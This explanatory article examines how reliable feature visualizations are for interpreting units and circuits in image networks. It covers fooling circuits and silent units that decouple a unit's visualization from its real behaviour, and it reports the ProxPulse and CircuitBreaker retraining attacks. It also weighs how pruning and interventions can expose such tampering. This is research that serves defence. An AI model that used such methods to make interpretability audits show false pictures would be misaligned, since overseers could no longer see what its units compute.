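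Good average accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy on any particular unit. In the covering test, accuracy was near chance or just above it for most units, much higher for a few, and clearly below chance for one. Accuracy for a given unit was usually similar whichever references people saw, so the visualization may not have caused the below-chance result.

None of these experiments used a manipulated network. If a fooling circuit gave each unit the visualization of another unit chosen at random, accuracy would probably fall to around 50%, because the images would be unrelated to the unit's responses to photographs. An auditor could not detect this from the average accuracy on ordinary networks.

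### Are more linear units easier to read?

Geirhos and colleagues inferred from their theory that simpler functions should be easier to understand from a visualization. They tested this on 84 units of Inception-V1, using the nine-network study's scores for how well people had interpreted each unit's visualizations.

They measured simplicity by how straight a path gradient ascent follows. For each unit, they started from 20 photographs that activated it strongly and ran 512 steps of feature visualization from each. At every step, they measured the angle between the current gradient and the next one. With plain gradient ascent, this angle would be 0 for an affine unit, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A larger angle means the direction of steepest increase has changed.

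Units with smaller angles over the first two steps of the run tended to have higher human scores (Spearman's correlation = −0.36, p = .001). Including more of the path weakened the correlation.

They also measured linearity globally, as the average distance between the ascent's path and a straight line from its first image to its last, divided by that line's length. This measure had almost no correlation with the human scores (0.02, p = .86).

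Early straightness has the stronger correlation with human scores, but it accounts for only about 13% of the variation in their ranking (the squared correlation is 0.13). With 84 units, the approximate 95% interval for this correlation runs from −0.53 to −0.16. The interval for the global measure runs from about −0.20 to 0.23, so that measure may still be weakly related to the scores.

The p-value of .001 probably overstates the evidence, because Geirhos and colleagues calculated the correlation for many numbers of steps and highlighted a result from the beginning of the path. The result would remain significant after a strict correction for 50 separate tests, but not for 511, the number of angles in a full run. The tests overlap heavily, so the right correction is somewhere in between. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence very preliminary.

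The result also doesn't confirm the theorems, which give no guarantee even for a perfectly affine unit with more than one input. The paths started from photographs, so the early angles show how straight the function is near strongly activating photographs. The strongly activating test photographs also came from that region, which might explain why only the early steps mattered.

It is therefore reasonable to test whether early straightness predicts how easily people can read new units, with the number of steps fixed in advance, but it can't yet be used to decide which visualizations to trust. The correlation doesn't show that making a unit more linear would make it easier to read, since some other property could affect both. Geirhos and colleagues suggest training networks to be more linear and measuring whether people then read their units better, which would test for a causal effect directly.

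## What happens to circuit claims that rest on visualizations?

A circuit is a connected set of units and weights to which researchers attribute a specific function, such as recognizing a car from its parts. To explain a circuit, they need to know what each unit detects, and they often infer this from feature visualizations. A misleading visualization can therefore lead to a false explanation of the circuit, though parts of the explanation don't depend on the visualization.

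In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued for studying circuits. They made three deliberately speculative claims: that networks consist of understandable features, that weights connect these features into understandable circuits, and that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Most of their examples come from Inception-V1.

### The parts of a circuit claim

One example is a unit in a fairly late layer that detects cars. It responds to wheels at the bottom of the image area it covers and to windows at the top. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, describe the same circuit with a third input, a unit for car bodies. The claim about the car detector combines three things:

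- the labels, or what each unit detects: windows, bodies, wheels or whole cars
- the weights, which give the strength and position of each connection, such as positive weights from the wheel unit at the bottom
- the function, or what the units compute together, which is to recognize a car by its windows, body and wheels.

Only the labels come from visualizations. Anyone can read the weights directly from the network, while an account of the function needs both.

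As an invented example, leave out the car body and suppose the car unit computes

car = max(0, 3 × wheel + 2 × window − 4).

The car unit outputs 1 if the wheel and window units both output 1, and 0 if only one of them does. Suppose a builder gives the wheel unit the visualization of a donut. A reader would conclude that the car unit responds to donuts below windows. She would correctly infer that it needs both inputs but misidentify one of them.

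In his talk *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) called visualizations "variable names" for units. A program with misleading variable names runs just as well, but people misread it. He also said that we can understand the weights only if we understand the units they connect. Mislabeling one unit can therefore spoil the explanation of every circuit that contains it.

The weights can provide some evidence for the labels. Wheels belong below windows, and randomly wrong labels would rarely fit the weights so well. But a builder who chooses the false pictures can choose ones that fit. For example, the wheel unit could display table legs, the window unit a tabletop and the car unit a table, which would fit the weights as well as the true labels do.

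Reading the weights also has problems. Hamblin and colleagues ask what justifies picking three of the connections to the car unit and ignoring the rest. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution, because the contribution is the weight times the activation. A weight of 3 from a unit that averages 0.1 contributes 0.3, while a weight of 0.5 from a unit that averages 4 contributes 2. In many parts of Inception-V1, there are also two convolutions between one unit and the next. Olah and colleagues multiply them into one set of weights and acknowledge that this ignores a ReLU.

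Some units have no single correct label. One unit in Inception-V1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected units have five meanings each, the weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships. The car circuit has this problem in the next layer, where the network spreads its car signal over several units that seem to detect mainly dogs. Even without any manipulation, a single visualization of such a unit might show only a dog and hide the unit's role in recognizing cars.

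### The evidence for curve detectors

The evidence for curve detectors is much stronger. These are units in an early layer of Inception-V1 that respond to curved lines, each most strongly to a different orientation. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) is a full article on ten of them, with most of the manual work on a single unit. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the network builds them.

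The visualizations of these units always showed curves, even when the researchers made the optimizer produce several different images. But the researchers warned that a unit might behave quite differently at lower activations, and that nothing replaces looking at its responses to photographs.

Cammarata therefore sampled more than 800 images from across the unit's whole activation range and, without seeing their activations, sorted them by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images without a curve. The groups separated cleanly by activation. When the researchers rotated photographs, one unit's response faded as the response of the unit for the next orientation grew. They also drew artificial curves with different radii and orientations, and the units responded mainly to their preferred orientations.

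Finally, the researchers inferred a method for detecting curves from the network's weights and hand-wrote a small program that used it to fill in the weights of a new network. According to Olah's talk, this replacement covered hundreds of units over five layers. Its curve units responded to drawn curves much as the original ones did.

The designs of the two constructions suggest which evidence would still be correct if someone had tampered with one of these curve units to give it a false visualization, but nobody has reported running these experiments on a manipulated network.

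| Evidence | With a fooling circuit | With silent units |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | False | False |
| Photographs from the whole activation range | Correct, apart from rare classifier errors | Correct |
| Rotated photographs | Probably correct | Probably correct |
| Drawn curves | Uncertain | Correct up to the natural maximum |
| Weights | Correct, and they include the added parts | Correct, and they include the added parts |
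| Hand-written replacement | As uncertain as the drawn curves | Correct up to the natural maximum |

Drawn curves are a difficult case because they are neither photographs nor optimized images. A fooling circuit's classifier is trained to distinguish only those two kinds, so it might classify a drawing as either. If it classified the drawing as an optimized image, the unit would pass on the false signal and might not respond to the curve. The researcher would then see a conflict between the unit's responses to drawings and its responses to photographs.

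The strongest drawings raised a curve unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average over the dataset. If that activation exceeded the curve unit's response to every photograph, a silent unit could become active and distort the result. Weaker drawings would still give the right answer.

### How much the curve evidence depends on visualization

The photographs Cammarata sorted are good evidence, but one person labeled them, and they concern a single unit. That unit is active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. To judge which activations matter, the researchers multiplied each activation by how often it occurs. For example, a response of 500 on one image in 10,000 would contribute 0.05 to the average, while a response of 20 on one image in 20 would contribute 1. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's output.

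The researchers attribute the rest to labeling errors and noise. They support this with pictures of what excited the unit in each image, many of which revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. To make each picture, they multiplied the activations in the layer below by the weights leading to the curve unit, then ran feature visualization on the resulting combination of units. The combination reflects the unit's real response to the image, but the picture is produced by feature visualization. If the units in the layer below had decoupled visualizations, the picture could show curves that weren't in the image.

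An explanation based on weights has a similar weakness if the labels for the lower units come from visualizations. For curve detectors, however, a researcher can avoid visualizations by starting at the first layer. Its weights apply directly to pixels, so she can see from them what pattern each unit responds to. She can then use those patterns to interpret the second layer's weights, and so on. This is practical because curve detectors are only a few layers above the pixels. The car unit is much further up, so tracing it back to the pixels would take a far larger explanation.

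The hand-written replacement tests the labels and the weights together. If the researchers had misunderstood how the units detect curves, weights based on that misunderstanding would be unlikely to reproduce the units' responses. But the comparison used drawn curves, so it can't rule out that the original units also respond to things other than curves. Olah and colleagues claim only that anything else that activates the units must be rare or activate them more weakly.

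### Finding a circuit by pruning

People chose the connections in these early circuits by hand. Hamblin and colleagues automated the choice by removing connections from a network while trying to preserve the responses of one unit, the circuit head. They worked with kernels, the small grids of weights that each connect one channel to a channel in the next layer. The aim is to find reduced weights θ̄ that minimize

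Σ |f(θ; xᵢ) − f(θ̄; xᵢ)|,

where f is the head's response, θ the original weights and xᵢ the photographs. The circuit may contain only a fixed number of kernels. Each kernel either keeps its original weights or becomes zero, and there is no retraining, so the result is something that was already in the network.

The method can't try every combination of kernels, so it gives each kernel a score. One version averages |w × ∂f/∂w| over the kernel's weights, which estimates how much the response would change without them. For example, if a weight is 0.5 and the response has a slope of 4 with respect to it, setting the weight to zero should change the response by about 2. The method adds up each kernel's scores over many photographs and keeps the highest-scoring kernels.

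Hamblin and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, two from each class. When they kept only 13 of 12,864 kernels for one unit in AlexNet's third layer, its responses still correlated highly with the original ones. Some units kept their responses with only 0.1% of the kernels, while others deteriorated quickly.

This method uses visualizations only to label the units after it has chosen the kernels, so a false visualization can mislead a reader about a pruned circuit but can't affect which connections the method selects.

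Pruning should remove silent units. An added convolution outputs zero for every photograph, even after small changes to its weights, so its kernels all score zero. Once they are removed, a visualization of the remaining circuit should show the original picture. Hamblin and colleagues visualize units within the pruned circuit rather than the full network.

A fooling circuit would cause more trouble. Pruning would remove the gate for the false signal, which is closed on photographs. But the classifier's output is also flat on photographs, so most of the classifier could get low scores and be removed too. The remaining gate might then block the true signal as well. These predictions follow from the scoring formula, but no experiment has tested them.

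### When both kinds of image change

*From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* tested pruned circuits in networks altered by retraining. The first manipulation, ProxPulse, changes both the visualizations and the top-activating photographs.

The researchers applied ProxPulse to whole layers, using the same two target photographs for every unit. Nearly all the visualizations in a layer turned into one pattern, and most units ended up with the same top photographs. This is a serious problem for anyone relying on the standard in *Zoom In*, which calls the combination of visualization and dataset photographs "already quite a strong argument". In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, at least, the two sources agreed but were both poor guides to most of a unit's behavior.

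That layer and two others differed greatly in how much of each unit's ranking of photographs stayed the same. The last column is calculated from Kendall's τ, which compares the order of pairs of photographs before and after.

| Layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, conv5 | 56.52% | 56.0% | 0.746 | 87% |
| AlexNet, conv4 | 56.52% | 55.7% | −0.276 | 36% |
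| ResNet-50, early layer | 80.3% | 79.62% | −0.377 | 31% |

In conv5, the units mostly kept their original preferences, so the new images misrepresent them. In conv4, nearly two thirds of the pairs changed order, and a typical unit responded more weakly to many photographs it had previously preferred. Because the units' behavior changed, the new conv4 visualizations are not decoupled from it in the strict sense, and they may be partly correct pictures of the changed units. Accuracy hardly fell in either case, presumably because the later layers adapted to the new signals during retraining.

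Pruned circuits changed much less than the images. For one conv5 unit, the researchers compared diagrams of the four most important channels in each layer. In every earlier layer, at least two of the four channels remained in the top four, and most of these kept similar visualizations. In ten randomly chosen conv5 circuits, the ranking of kernel scores also stayed close to the original.

When the researchers kept only 30% of the kernels in the conv5 circuit, the head's original visualization largely came back. They concluded that ProxPulse makes only a minor modification to the network, which pruning can remove. An auditor could check for such a modification by visualizing a unit at several levels of pruning and looking for a sudden change. But pruning may also change an ordinary unit's visualization, so the auditor would need to know how much change is normal.

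The conv4 circuits are harder to interpret. They too kept at least half of their channels per layer, and their kernel scores stayed strongly correlated with the original ones, although the units now ranked photographs very differently. One possible reason is that the scores use absolute values, so a circuit can keep its channels and still compute something different. For example, if a weight changes from 0.5 to −0.5 and the slope stays at 4, its score is still 2, but it now lowers the response instead of raising it.

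### Changing the circuit behind a unit

The second manipulation, CircuitBreaker, aims to change a circuit while preserving its head. The researchers retrained AlexNet to alter circuits for ten units in each of its last three convolutional layers, one circuit at a time. The network's accuracy stayed about the same, and the heads largely kept their visualizations. In one example, the visualization became less similar to the original but kept its circular outline.

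The circuits leading to these units looked quite different from the old ones. The new kernel rankings correlated only weakly with the old rankings, except in the head's own layer, and the diagrams contained mostly different channels. The researchers found both the old and the new circuits plausible from the pictures. For example, one unit seemed to detect round objects with a vertical axis, and each of its circuits contained parts that could explain this. A plausible story about how parts combine is therefore weak evidence that a network combines them that way.

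It is less clear whether CircuitBreaker changed how the network computes these responses or only which kernels score highly. The pruned circuits reproduced their heads' responses about as well after retraining as before, which seems to suggest that the computation changed. But the researchers kept 60% of the kernels in these circuits, so an originally important kernel could have fallen from the top of the ranking to the middle and still be in the circuit, with the same function. A better test would be to remove the originally important kernels from the retrained network and measure how much the head's responses change.

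The measure of change in the visualizations also has a problem. The researchers wanted to know whether units had only swapped roles, which would scramble the rankings without changing the explanation. They describe a ratio that divides a new picture's highest similarity to any original picture in the layer by its similarity to the same unit's original picture. Because the same unit's picture is among those compared for the highest similarity, the ratio can't be below 1 when similarities are positive, yet most of the reported values are. They probably plotted the inverse, in which case a value below 1 would mean that the new picture most resembles another unit's original picture, which a swap would also produce.

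Attacking many circuits at once was harder. With 30 heads in conv4, accuracy fell to 55.83%. Kendall's τ for the kernel scores in earlier layers was around 0.6, which means about 80% of pairs of scores kept their order. One of the two circuits shown from this experiment had barely changed. The abstract of the version published in 2026 also reports that the attack lowered the correlation from nearly perfect to about 0.6. The attack noticeably changed the circuits but did not completely replace them.

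CircuitBreaker also bears on the third claim in *Zoom In*, that similar circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors in AlexNet, Inception-V1, VGG19 and a ResNet, but called their evidence anecdotal. The retrained AlexNets suggest that networks with the same architecture and nearly the same accuracy can have different circuits for similar units. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because the researchers set out to produce it.

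### Interventions as the test

People who study circuits can reply that they use visualizations only to form hypotheses, which they then test by intervening in the network. Olah and colleagues write that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when its weights change. In his talk, Olah asked how researchers can know they aren't fooling themselves, and described a test in which removing a unit that detected right-facing heads and necks caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

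This kind of test still works when a visualization is decoupled, because it measures the effect on photographs. Switching off a unit that responds to feathers but whose visualization shows a donut would change the network's answers for photographs with feathers, not donuts, whichever method the builder had used to decouple the two.

The reply is fair to the work on curve detectors, but it doesn't describe all of the original research. Olah and colleagues list feature visualization first among their arguments for curve detectors and say that it establishes a causal link, because the optimizer added everything in the image to increase the unit's response. That link holds for the optimized image, but the fooling circuit shows that it needn't hold for photographs.

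Few units have received the full set of tests. Olah said in his talk that his team understood about 3,000 of the roughly 10,000 units in Inception-V1 quite well. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months. They also defend the quicker approach of relying on visualizations and dataset photographs, which they argue are together strong evidence of what a unit does. *Zoom In* describes the car circuit without reporting an intervention, and the dog-head article that would test a circuit by editing its weights was still only planned.

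Geirhos and colleagues also accept visualizations for exploration, so they and the circuits researchers mostly disagree about how much a visualization can establish before anyone has tested it on photographs.

### How stable are the results of an intervention?

An intervention on one photograph can also mislead. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied methods that find circuits by measuring how much each component affects the output. They found that a component's measured effect varied greatly from one input to another, even when calculated exactly. Automated methods for finding circuits inherited and amplified this variation, and fast approximations added further error.

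For example, switching off a wheel unit might lower the car unit's response by 10 on one photograph and raise it by 2 on another. The average effect is a drop of 4, which matches neither photograph. A claim about the circuit should therefore give the average over many photographs and how much the effect varies. The pruning method adds up scores over 2,000 photographs, which reduces the influence of any single one. But its scores are gradient-based estimates, and a circuit chosen from a different set of photographs might contain different kernels.

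Better labels wouldn't remove this instability, because it doesn't come from visualizations. In the car example, Méloux and colleagues' result concerns which connections matter, while a decoupled visualization affects how a researcher interprets the connected units. A researcher could identify the right connections but misinterpret the units, or the reverse.

The problem with labels may extend beyond images. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* notes that people also label units in language models based on the prompts that activate them most. However, the experiments with ProxPulse and CircuitBreaker covered only image classifiers.
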